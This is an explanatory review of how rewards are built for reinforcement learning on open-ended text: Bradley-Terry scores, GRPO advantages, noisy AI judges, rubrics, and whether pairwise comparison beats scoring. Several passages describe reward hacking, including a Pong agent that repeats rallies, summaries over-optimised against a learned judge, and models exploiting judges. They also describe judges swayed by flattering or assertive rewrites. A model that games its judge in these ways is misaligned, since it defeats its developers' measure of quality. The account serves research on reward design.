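# Pairwise preference rewards for open-ended generation and the problem of judge position bias

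## How language models are trained on judgments of quality

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. For some tasks, an answer is either right or wrong, so a short program can supply the reward. No such program exists for open-ended generation, which includes fiction, role-play, advice and much ordinary conversation, because many different responses are acceptable and nobody can check any one of them as correct. The rewards for these tasks have to come from a judgment of quality.

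*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes responses from four versions of a small model playing Li Bai, the eighth-century Chinese poet. A user had asked what can make people feel warm and comforted. One version lists family, friendship, love, sunshine and pleasant music, which anyone might have said. Another names the company of friends and family. A third adds the scent of books and ink, all in one line. The last raises a cup to the moon, mentions poetry and wine, and continues for several more lines of verse and stage directions. This long response is the most in character, but it repeats itself, and a reader who wanted a quick answer might well prefer the one-line response. Training involves the same kind of choice among responses from a single model. The model writes eight responses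 to one message, and the training method has to determine which to encourage and by how much.

Mathematical answers are easier to judge than open-ended text because a rule can check them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule compares it with the known result. The reward can be as simple as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The developer, DeepSeek, kept learned judges out of this part of training because it had seen models exploit them in long runs. It still needed them for helpfulness and safety, which no rule can check, so a later stage of the same training added learned preference rewards, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) recounts.

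### Judges and reward hacking

A judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate responses. In pointwise scoring, the judge gives a number to one response on its own. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Cao and colleagues wrote a prompt of each kind for the same role-playing task. Their scoring prompt contains the character's description, the user's question and one answer, and the judge must reply with a whole number from 0 to 5. Their comparison prompt contains two answers, A and B, and the judge must reply with a fixed sentence that names one of them, so it cannot declare a tie. Both prompts use nearly the same criteria, which are fidelity to the character, tone, safety and brevity, but the scoring prompt also bans responses that evaluate themselves or try to influence the judge.

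That ban is meant to prevent reward hacking, which is raising the reward by exploiting flaws in the judge instead of doing the task better. The problem is older than chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a program trained to play the video game Pong on a learned reward. When that reward was fitted only to comparisons gathered at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

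Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured the effect in text. They trained summarising models with increasing amounts of optimisation against a learned judge's score, then asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less than the judge predicted, and eventually the judge's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

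Developers therefore usually penalise the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward for a response y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ]

where r is the judge's score, π and π_start are the probabilities of the response under the current policy and under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy has become eight times as likely as the starting model to write a certain response. The natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.08, so with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.21 of its reward. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and the name KL penalty comes from there. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it: it discourages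 the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the policy close to the sort of text on which the judge learned. The penalty has no information about quality, though. It taxes a fresh and excellent response exactly as much as an equally unfamiliar trick.

### From comparisons to a score

In the early work the judgments came from people, and people mostly compared. A comparison gives a winner and a loser, while the optimiser needs a number for each response. The standard bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

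P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each response has a hidden score r, and the gap between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. If r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the gap is 1 and a person should prefer a about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises this to about 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one will beat the other.

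To turn this into a judge, developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs that people have already compared. For each pair, they compute the loss −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) and adjust the model to reduce it. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if people preferred a and 1.31 if they preferred b, so a verdict that contradicts the current scores changes them much more than one that agrees with them. After tens of thousands of pairs, the model, now called a scalar reward model, can score responses that nobody has compared.

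The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves every prediction the same, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it by shifting the scores until the reference summaries averaged zero. Because people compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would fit the data equally well. A poem and a recipe that both score 2 are therefore not necessarily equal in quality.

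The formula also treats every departure from the expected winner as chance. A 73% preference might come from one reader who wavers or from a group in which about a quarter have different taste, but the fitted score is the same. Christiano and colleagues corrected for carelessness by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people still make mistakes when the gap between two options is enormous.

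### From human raters to AI judges

Working with simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They used comparisons because they had found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, although it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for backflips by hand. Training ran for hundreds or thousands of hours of simulated experience, too long for a person to judge every step, so they used a reward learned from the comparisons instead.

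Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general requests, about 57% of which were for open-ended generation and brainstorming. Raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. They preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Agreement was moderate, with two raters agreeing about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of raters outside its training data about 70% of the time.

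Human labelling was expensive. Stiennon and colleagues report thousands of hours of it for their training set. A cheaper option was to have a language model judge the responses, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that this sharply cuts the cost of annotation but introduces the judge's own biases. These include favouring its own outputs and position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Many of these judges are generative reward models, which give their verdict as text, often after some written reasoning.

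An AI judge can also evaluate responses at every training step, which a person could not do. The training runs of Cao and colleagues took 400 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. Each run therefore produced roughly 100,000 responses to judge, more than the number of comparisons in the whole summarisation dataset. AI judges made it practical to compare two responses that the policy had only just written.

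### From rewards to updates

A reward of 4 means little until one knows what else the policy could have written. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Stiennon and Ouyang used, deals with this by training a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the standard of comparison. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that cuts the models held in memory for this part of the work from three to two. The advantage of response i, which sets the direction and size of its update, is

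A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the policy writes four responses as Li Bai and a judge scores them 5, 4, 2 and 1. The mean is 3 and the deviations from it are 2, 1, −1 and −2. Their squares average 2.5, so the standard deviation is 1.58. Dividing each deviation by 1.58 gives advantages of 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) of the first two responses more likely and every token of the other two less likely, in proportion to each response's advantage.

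If the scores had been 50, 40, 20 and 10, the advantages would have been identical, because the division removes the scale. The division can also magnify small differences. Scores of 5, 4, 4 and 4 yield advantages of 1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for each of the others. A one-point difference, which may be only noise in the judge's scoring, therefore gives the first response a larger advantage than the top response in the first group received. If all four responses score 4, the numerators are zero and the judge's scores provide no training signal for that prompt.

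Clipping and a KL penalty limit the update. Cao and colleagues set the clipping limit to 0.2, so a token in a good response brings no further benefit once it is 1.2 times as probable as it was when the policy generated it. GRPO subtracts the KL penalty separately from the training objective, which keeps it out of the advantages. The penalty's strength, β, was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in the role-playing experiments, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a work on mathematical reasoning, omits the penalty.

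*DeepSeekMath* says that group-relative advantages suit reward models, since these are usually trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to such comparisons determines rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and subtracting the group's mean reward cancels that constant.

### What "pairwise" can refer to

The word "pairwise" causes confusion because it can describe how a judge is prompted or how its model was trained, and neither determines what the optimiser receives. The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues learned entirely from comparisons, yet during reinforcement learning it scores one response at a time, which is called pointwise scoring. Developers can also train a scalar reward model without comparisons, using labels for single responses such as correct or incorrect. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework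 for RLHF*, used comparisons at both stages, training a judge on about 262,000 human comparisons and then having it compare each new response with a fixed reference response.

| Method | What the judge sees | How the judge learned its task | What the optimiser receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | one response | human comparisons | a score with no fixed range |
| Cao and colleagues, baselines | one response | instructions in a prompt | a whole number from 0 to 5 |
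| Cao and colleagues, pairwise method | two responses | instructions in a prompt | a positive number for a winner, a negative one for a loser |
| Xu and colleagues | two responses | human comparisons | a probability of winning, from 0 to 1 |

The last column holds a number in every row. Cao and colleagues describe their method as needing no scalar rewards. This is true of the judge, which never produces a score, but the optimiser still needs one number per response, so someone has to decide how large a reward to assign to a win.

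## Why a reliable score is hard to obtain for subjective work

The most direct way to score a response is to ask a judge for a number. Researchers who train models on fiction and other open-ended tasks object that competent readers disagree about quality, that scores have no common scale and bunch together as the policy improves, and that the models producing them often predict readers' choices badly. Each objection is partly right, but some apply equally to pairwise comparisons, and others have easier remedies than giving up scores.

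### Disagreement among readers

A story has no answer key, so scoring it relies on readers' opinions, which depend heavily on who the readers are. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 pairwise judgments from 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. When the AI systems worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers preferred the human excerpts for quality of writing, with odds of nearly eight to one, while the general readers favoured the AI excerpts. The trained readers also agreed with one another more about quality of writing, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 for the general readers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

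Much of this disagreement follows a pattern. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, used five datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers to estimate how much each reader's preferences depended on 17 features of the text, such as coherence and average sentence length. The readers fell into two clusters. Most non-experts valued readability and textual richness, while most experts valued the development of themes and rhetorical variety. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, also found a pattern in general preference data, where most disagreements came from vague requests or the style of the response and could not be explained by carelessness.

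A Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as chance, so it cannot represent readers with opposing tastes. If half the readers prefer a lush version of a story and the other half prefer a plain one, the model gives both versions the same score, even though no reader thinks they are equally good.

However, readers sometimes agree well. In *RAVEL* (2026), 36 people with writing expertise scored AI-written texts, two people per text, with a kappa of 0.71. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) cites similarly strong agreement on a five-part scale for psychological depth in stories. So quality is not arbitrary just because there is no answer key, at least when the raters have similar backgrounds or definite criteria. Agreement also depends on how much the texts differ, since almost anyone can tell a fluent story from a broken one.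 In reinforcement learning, all the responses in a group come from the same model, so experts may agree less about them.

The lowest of these figures, 0.08, came from readers choosing between two excerpts, so disagreement is a poor argument for replacing scores with comparisons. The developer has to decide whose taste the judge should represent in either case.

### No common scale

The second complaint is mathematical. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, comparisons cannot set a common zero point for different prompts. To check this, choose any number c(x) for each prompt x and define new scores r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses a and b, the difference is then

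r′(x, a) − r′(x, b) = r(x, a) + c(x) − r(x, b) − c(x) = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, so every predicted probability and the loss on every training pair also stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, states this as a general proposition. For example, if two poems written for one prompt score 2 and 1, and two recipes written for another also score 2 and 1, the recipes' scores can be raised to 7 and 6 without contradicting any human verdict, because people compared only responses to the same prompt.

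This argument applies only if every comparison is between responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require this. Enough comparisons across prompts would link the separate scales and leave only one arbitrary constant for the whole dataset. The paper also shows that, if scores are normally distributed, responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, which makes the labels more reliable. But raters would have to answer some odd questions, such as whether one response is better as a poem than another is as a recipe.

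Ordinary GRPO training with a single reward model does not need such comparisons. It subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant, so the lack of a fixed zero point does not affect training.

The offset c(x) matters again when a developer uses the scores for anything else. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent (2025) trained a scalar reward model for creative writing on 200,000 human comparisons. During reinforcement learning, they discarded groups in which every reward was above a high threshold or below a low one, since such groups provide little training signal. A fixed threshold is equally strict across prompts only if c(x) is the same for all of them, which Bradley-Terry training does not ensure. Combining rewards raises a related problem that subtracting the mean does not solve. To add a writing score to a score for following instructions, the developer has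 to decide how many points of style are worth one broken rule.

Judges prompted to score from 0 to 5 have a stated scale, but each uses it differently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, found that each judge erred in its own direction, and that its severity hardly changed with the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. A constant severity also cancels within a group if one judge scores the whole group. The training signal then comes entirely from the score differences within the group, so only their accuracy matters.

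### Scores that bunch together

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, argue that these differences become useless as training succeeds. They worked with agents, meaning language models that use tools over many steps, on tasks such as planning a trip. As the policy improves, its responses become more alike, and a pointwise judge gives them all nearly the same score, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1, but the noise in the judge's scores does not shrink. Zhang and colleagues call the result discriminative collapse. To demonstrate it, they took a group of responses to one query during training and scored each response repeatedly. The scores for a single response varied about as much as the scores between responses. This example illustrates the problem, but one query can't show how common it is.

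GRPO's normalisation makes the problem worse. Scores of 8.6, 8.5, 8.5 and 8.4 have a standard deviation of about 0.071, and scores of 9, 7, 7 and 5 have a standard deviation of about 1.41, but both groups get advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A lead of a tenth of a point therefore pushes the policy as strongly as a lead of two points.

Small differences between scores are unreliable because judges are not precise to a tenth of a point. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small GPT models score responses to 29 questions 50 times over. About 45% of the variance in scores came from judges giving the same response different scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the 8.6 and 8.4 above were true averages and each rating had normally distributed noise of that size, the better response would get the higher score only about 59% of the time. With true averages of 9 and 5, it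 would almost always get the higher score.

Scores also bunch when judges give nearly everything top marks. *QUEST* (2026) describes training research agents with a judge that marked each criterion as not satisfied, partially satisfied or satisfied. The overall score was close to the maximum in about half of all cases. The developers then tried comparing the policy's reports with a report by a stronger model, but the policy lost nearly every time. Comparisons can therefore produce bunched scores too if the opponent is badly matched.

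A good way to avoid amplifying noise is to stop dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as r = f + ε, where f is the true quality and ε is noise with variance τ². The variance of the rewards in a group is then about Var(f) + τ². When τ² is much larger than Var(f), dividing by the standard deviation amplifies differences that are mostly noise. In an experiment with a Bradley-Terry-style reward, removing the division improved both the win rates and the diversity of the model's responses.

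In the example group with scores near 8.5, Var(f) is 0.005 and τ² is 0.36, so only about 1% of the variance reflects quality. In the group with scores from 9 to 5, Var(f) is 2 and the share is about 85%. Removing the division makes the first group affect the policy much less, as it should, but the ranking within that group remains just as unreliable. A policy whose responses have all become similar would receive small updates in mostly random directions, which is safer than receiving large ones, but it would still learn very little.

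One can also reduce the noise itself. Averaging ratings does this slowly, because reducing a standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.1 takes 36 ratings of every response. Lowering the sampling temperature requires no extra ratings. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the researchers' choice of temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores, and one judge became fully repeatable at temperature zero. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) proposes deriving finer, repeatable ratings from information inside the judge. A scalar reward model is normally repeatable already, because it computes its score without sampling text.

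A repeatable score can still be inaccurate. A judge that always ranks the 8.4 response above the 8.6 one has no noise in this sense, but it is still wrong, and averaging its scores cannot correct the error. The important test for scalar reward models is therefore how often their scores agree with readers.

### How well scalar models predict taste

The most cited evidence against them here is WritingPreferenceBench, a test that *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced. Its 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, cover eight genres, from functional documents to poetry. Twenty language models wrote the texts. The researchers removed those with serious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair entered the test if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ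 greatly. These filters were meant to leave only differences in creativity, style and emotional effect.

The headline accuracies are 52.7% for scalar reward models, 53.9% for general language models prompted as judges, and 81.8% for generative reward models that reason before they decide. Guessing would give 50%. The three figures are not directly comparable, so they are not decisive evidence against scalar scores.

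| Type of judge | How the researchers asked | Headline | What the headline covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | score each text alone, higher score wins | 52.7% | mean of four models over both languages |
| Prompted judges | show both texts, ask which is better and why | 53.9% | mean of 14 models |
| Generative reward models | written reasoning, then a verdict | 81.8% | the best of three models, in English only |

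The best generative model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. All three average about 65% over both languages, which is the fairer figure to compare with the scalar models' average of 52.7%. The scalar average is also questionable because one of the four models was built to judge mathematics, and its English results match another model's in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error in the table. The best scalar model scored 62.6% in English, slightly more than two of the three generative models.

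The results also do not isolate the effect of comparing two responses. The prompted judges were given both texts and still did barely better than chance on average, so access to both is not enough. Reasoning is an equally plausible explanation for the generative models' lead, but it is not enough either, since prompted judges built for reasoning did no better than the others, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English. It is also not entirely clear how the texts were presented to the generative models. *Beyond Correctness* describes these models as reasoning before a preference judgment, but also lists them under a procedure that compares two separate scores. They differ from the scalar models in training, base models and written reasoning, and any of these could account for the gap.

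*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence that a reliable score can be obtained for subjective work. The researchers paired stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction to prompts, and treated the one with clearly more upvotes as better. They balanced the pairs for length and trained judges on 43,827 of them. On 2,480 newer pairs, a scalar Bradley-Terry model agreed with the readers 78% of the time. A generative model that saw both stories and answered with a single letter did about as well, but its accuracy fell to 72% when it also wrote out its reasoning. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%.

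So a scalar model can learn a subjective preference if its training data contain that preference. The low scores on WritingPreferenceBench probably reflect what those models had learned more than the format of their output. But the *LitBench* model seems to have learned a rather narrow preference. Fein and colleagues had GPT models write 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts and used their scalar model to pick the best and the worst. People preferred the story picked as best over the worst only 56.4% of the time. On four of five other writing benchmarks, the model's accuracy was between 47% and 54%. Upvotes also reflect humour, good timing and an author's reputation, so a model trained on them may learn these along with literary quality.

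The test with new stories resembles reinforcement learning much more than the Reddit pairs do, because language models wrote the texts and the judge had to sort many attempts at the same prompt. Accuracy of 56% on extreme pairs is a weak basis for a reward. Professional data and a more elaborate judge do not remove the difficulty. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 pairs labelled by screenwriters to train a judge that compares two story continuations and writes out its reasoning. This judge agreed with professionals 68% of the time. The test sets differ too much to rank these judges against each other.

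### Rubrics and checklists

A single score for quality asks the judge to weigh everything at once. A rubric breaks the question into criteria and lets the judge decide each one separately, so the score has a more definite meaning while the judge still sees only one response. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which deals with medicine and science, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labels them as essential, important, optional or pitfalls. If criterion k has weight w_k, and z_k is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, a common formula for the reward is

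r = Σ w_k z_k / Σ max(w_k, 0)

For a reply in the voice of Li Bai, a rubric might give 5 points for staying in character, 3 for answering the question and 1 for an image from nature, and subtract 2 for repetition. A reply that stays in character and answers the question but repeats itself scores (5 + 3 − 2) / 9, or 0.67.

Yes-or-no criteria create many ties. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared them with ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion in medicine and science. Ratings reduced ties within groups in all eight settings, and policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, often by small margins. With the stronger of two judges, ratings led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, even though they matched the reference verdicts less often than yes-or-no answers did. A judge's accuracy therefore imperfectly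 predicts its value in training, perhaps because a policy can learn more from a slightly less accurate score that separates responses than from an accurate tie.

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) generates a separate rubric for every writing request. A language model proposes 15 to 20 qualities that the text should have, merges them into five to eight, and describes what each range of scores would look like in practice. The judge scores every quality, and the reward is the total divided by the maximum. On WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.681 to 0.863 and the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.713 to 0.871. These are large gains, but an automated critic assigned the scores, and the reward was only one of the changes. The models also learned from selected examples by a larger model and were given a rubric with each request. A more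 controlled test changed only the rubrics, replacing them with ones that a model had written in a single step. The original rubrics led to a score 0.097 higher.

Checklists work best for requirements that can be stated exactly. Liao and colleagues give the example of an advertising slogan that must begin with the letter X and contain at most 15 words. In their illustration, a slogan that breaks these rules gets a scalar writing score of 9.0, while one that follows them gets 8.9. To prevent such rankings, a second model checks the constraints, and the method lowers the score of each response that violates them until it is below the group's average. Suppose three responses have a total score of 19, and one that scores 8 breaks a rule. Subtracting 4 from its score leaves it at 4, below the new group mean of 5, so its advantage is negative. With this method, nobody has to decide in advance how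 many points to deduct for a broken rule.

In experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, the combined method raised the WritingBench score from 6.14 to 7.93 out of 10, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of exact instructions such as word counts, rose from 83.4% to 86.7%. Human experts preferred the combined method's texts in 72.75% of comparisons. Training on the writing score alone reduced IFEval accuracy to 80.4%, while training on the checklist alone reduced the WritingBench score to 5.73.

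A checklist of exact constraints can penalize a slogan for being too long, but two slogans that follow every rule receive the same reward even if one is much better. Broader rubrics capture more of the difference by including criteria such as imagery or argument, but the judge then has to make subjective decisions again, one criterion at a time. Rubric scores can also bunch together. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that scores on many criteria fell in a narrow range within a group, and its method spreads them out before adding them up. This gives small differences more weight, but it doesn't show whether the judge ordered the responses correctly.

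## Whether comparing is more reliable than scoring

The main alternative to these scores is to show the judge two responses and ask which is better. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train creative-writing models with such a judge and give the usual reasons for it. They argue that a score such as 8 out of 10 means little without a fixed reference, whereas a comparison needs no scale. They also claim that comparing makes reward hacking less likely, for example by weakening judges' preference for long responses. The evidence for the first claim is good, but studies of length and other superficial features mostly contradict the second.

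### Thurstone's law

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. One of his examples is a person who looks at specimens of handwriting and decides which is more excellent. Each specimen causes some reaction in the observer, and the observer picks the one that seems better on that occasion. In the simplest version of the law, each item has a quality w, and every comparison adds normally distributed noise to the difference between two qualities:

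P(a beats b) = Φ((w_a − w_b) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the gap in quality equals σ, the better item wins about 84% of the time. A gap half as large gives 69%, and no gap gives 50%. The Bradley-Terry formula works the same way but uses a slightly different curve.

Thurstone, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, writes that the law of comparative judgment applies ideally to one observer who judges every pair several hundred times. With that many verdicts, the share of wins shows how far apart two items are. A single verdict shows only which item seemed better, and it is rarely practical to collect more than one or two verdicts per pair during training.

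### Human raters

Anyone can turn two scores into a comparison but not the reverse, so scores would contain strictly more information if people compared two things by scoring each and subtracting. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people do this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*. In seven experiments with 100 online workers each, they randomly asked each worker either to give numbers or to choose between pairs. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

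Direct comparisons had the lower error rate in all seven tasks. When workers compared distances between cities, 17% of their answers were wrong, against 46% of the comparisons derived from numerical estimates. For the areas of circles, the figures were 6% and 18%. The advantage was smallest in the task most like judging writing, in which workers rated advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance. Taglines have no correct ranking, so the researchers measured how often workers disagreed with one another. They disagreed 29% of the time when comparing and 31% when scoring.

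A comparison also has to be less noisy to be worth as much, because it reports only a winner. Suppose a judge perceives the gap between two responses, δ, with normal noise of standard deviation σ. Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely an observation determines an unknown quantity. If the judge reported the perceived gap itself, the information about δ would be 1/σ². If the judge reports only the winner, it is

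φ(δ/σ)² / (σ² Φ(δ/σ) [1 − Φ(δ/σ)])

where φ is the normal density. When the two responses are equally good, this is 2/π, or 64%, of what the full report would provide. When the gap is 2σ, it is 13%, and at 3σ it is below 2%. A bare verdict therefore loses little information about a close pair and nearly all of it about a lopsided one, where everyone already knows the winner and only the size of the gap is in doubt.

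*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) derives conditions under which comparing items gives a smaller worst-case error than scoring them, and conditions under which scoring does. These conditions depend on how noisy each method is and how widely the items vary in quality. Once there are enough judgments, the number of items and the number of judgments do not matter. Shah and colleagues therefore advise measuring the noise of both methods on a few examples with known answers before choosing one.

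### AI judges on ordinary pairs

*Who can we trust?* (2026) summarises the common view that AI judges, too, are more stable and closer to human opinion when they compare responses than when they score them. The best recent support comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), in which GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses both ways. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it compared them directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9%.

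Landesberg used reference scores supplied with the data to measure how much of the possible improvement over a random choice each format achieved. Separate scoring achieved 21.1% and comparison achieved 61.2%, with most of the difference coming from breaking ties. When GPT-5's scores tied but the reference scores did not, its comparisons were right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could often detect a difference that its scores did not show. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with a small gap in reference scores to 94.1% for pairs with a large gap.

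These figures somewhat overstate how well both formats perform, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. Comparison did better than scoring on single pairs, but worse in a stricter test where the judge had to find the best of four responses by comparing every pair, and the tokens used were counted. This was true both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a smaller trial with GPT-5.

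Coarse scores explain only part of the gap between comparing and scoring. One can make scores finer by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of taking a single whole number. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tried this in *The Comparative Trap* on 358 ordinary pairs from the chat part of RewardBench, a test for reward models. Four GPT judges were still about 4 to 12 percentage points more accurate when they compared responses than when they scored them this way.

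### Superficial features

The main finding of Jeong and colleagues was less favourable to comparison. Earlier work had shown that AI judges favour long responses and an authoritative tone, and Jeong and colleagues suspected that seeing two responses together made this worse. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar, in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but does not follow it. In one pair, the instruction is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One response describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room, while the other lists applications in medicine, finance and elsewhere. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the list because it was more comprehensive, although the user had asked for only one example.

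The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human preference. The ordinary pairs come from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, and judges could also declare ties on these pairs.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs: scoring | Ordinary pairs: comparing | Misleading pairs: scoring | Misleading pairs: comparing | Misleading pairs: comparing after separate analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
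| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 |

Every judge did better by comparing responses when the pairs were ordinary, but by scoring them when the pairs were misleading. Jeong and colleagues also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the response it chose but had given that flaw too little weight.

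Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each response without seeing the other, then gives it both analyses and asks for a winner. On misleading pairs, this brought GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini back to the level of separate scoring. Asking for two analyses in the same format while showing both responses helped both models much less, so the separation seems to matter more than the extra writing. On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR changed accuracy by about three points or less, sometimes for the worse. It requires an additional call to the judge for each response, but the judge can reuse that analysis in every comparison involving the response.

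All of these judges are now old, and the harm from comparing was much smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found no trend toward less harm with better judges among four open models, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with more than 70 billion.

The researchers used a language model to add distractor features to responses, meaning features that should not affect the verdict. The model rewrote each response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged and preserve any mistakes. In one experiment, the researchers took pairs from MT-Bench, recorded which response the judge preferred, and rewrote the other one. The judge switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when it compared the two directly, but in only 9% when it scored them separately.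 Larger judges switched about as often as smaller ones. Position bias is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers combined verdicts from both orders.

These switches were not necessarily errors, since MT-Bench has no objective answer and a rewrite might improve a response. An insensitive judge can also have a low switch rate, since one that gave every response a 5 would never switch.

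A second experiment addresses both points. The researchers adapted 400 prompts from IFEval so that each had three formatting rules, such as a set number of paragraphs or required words, and used a program to check whether responses followed them. They told the judges to consider only these rules. When both responses followed every rule and one had a distractor, the correct verdict was a tie. Separate scores tied in 84.6% to 93.2% of these cases, depending on the judge, while direct comparisons tied in only 2.4% to 7.3%, although the prompt allowed ties.

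The researchers then made rule-breaking responses more assertive and paired them with plain responses that followed all the rules. Comparisons became much less accurate when the assertive response broke one or two rules, but the accuracy of scores hardly changed. The scores separated good responses from bad ones here, so their stability was not due only to insensitivity to quality.

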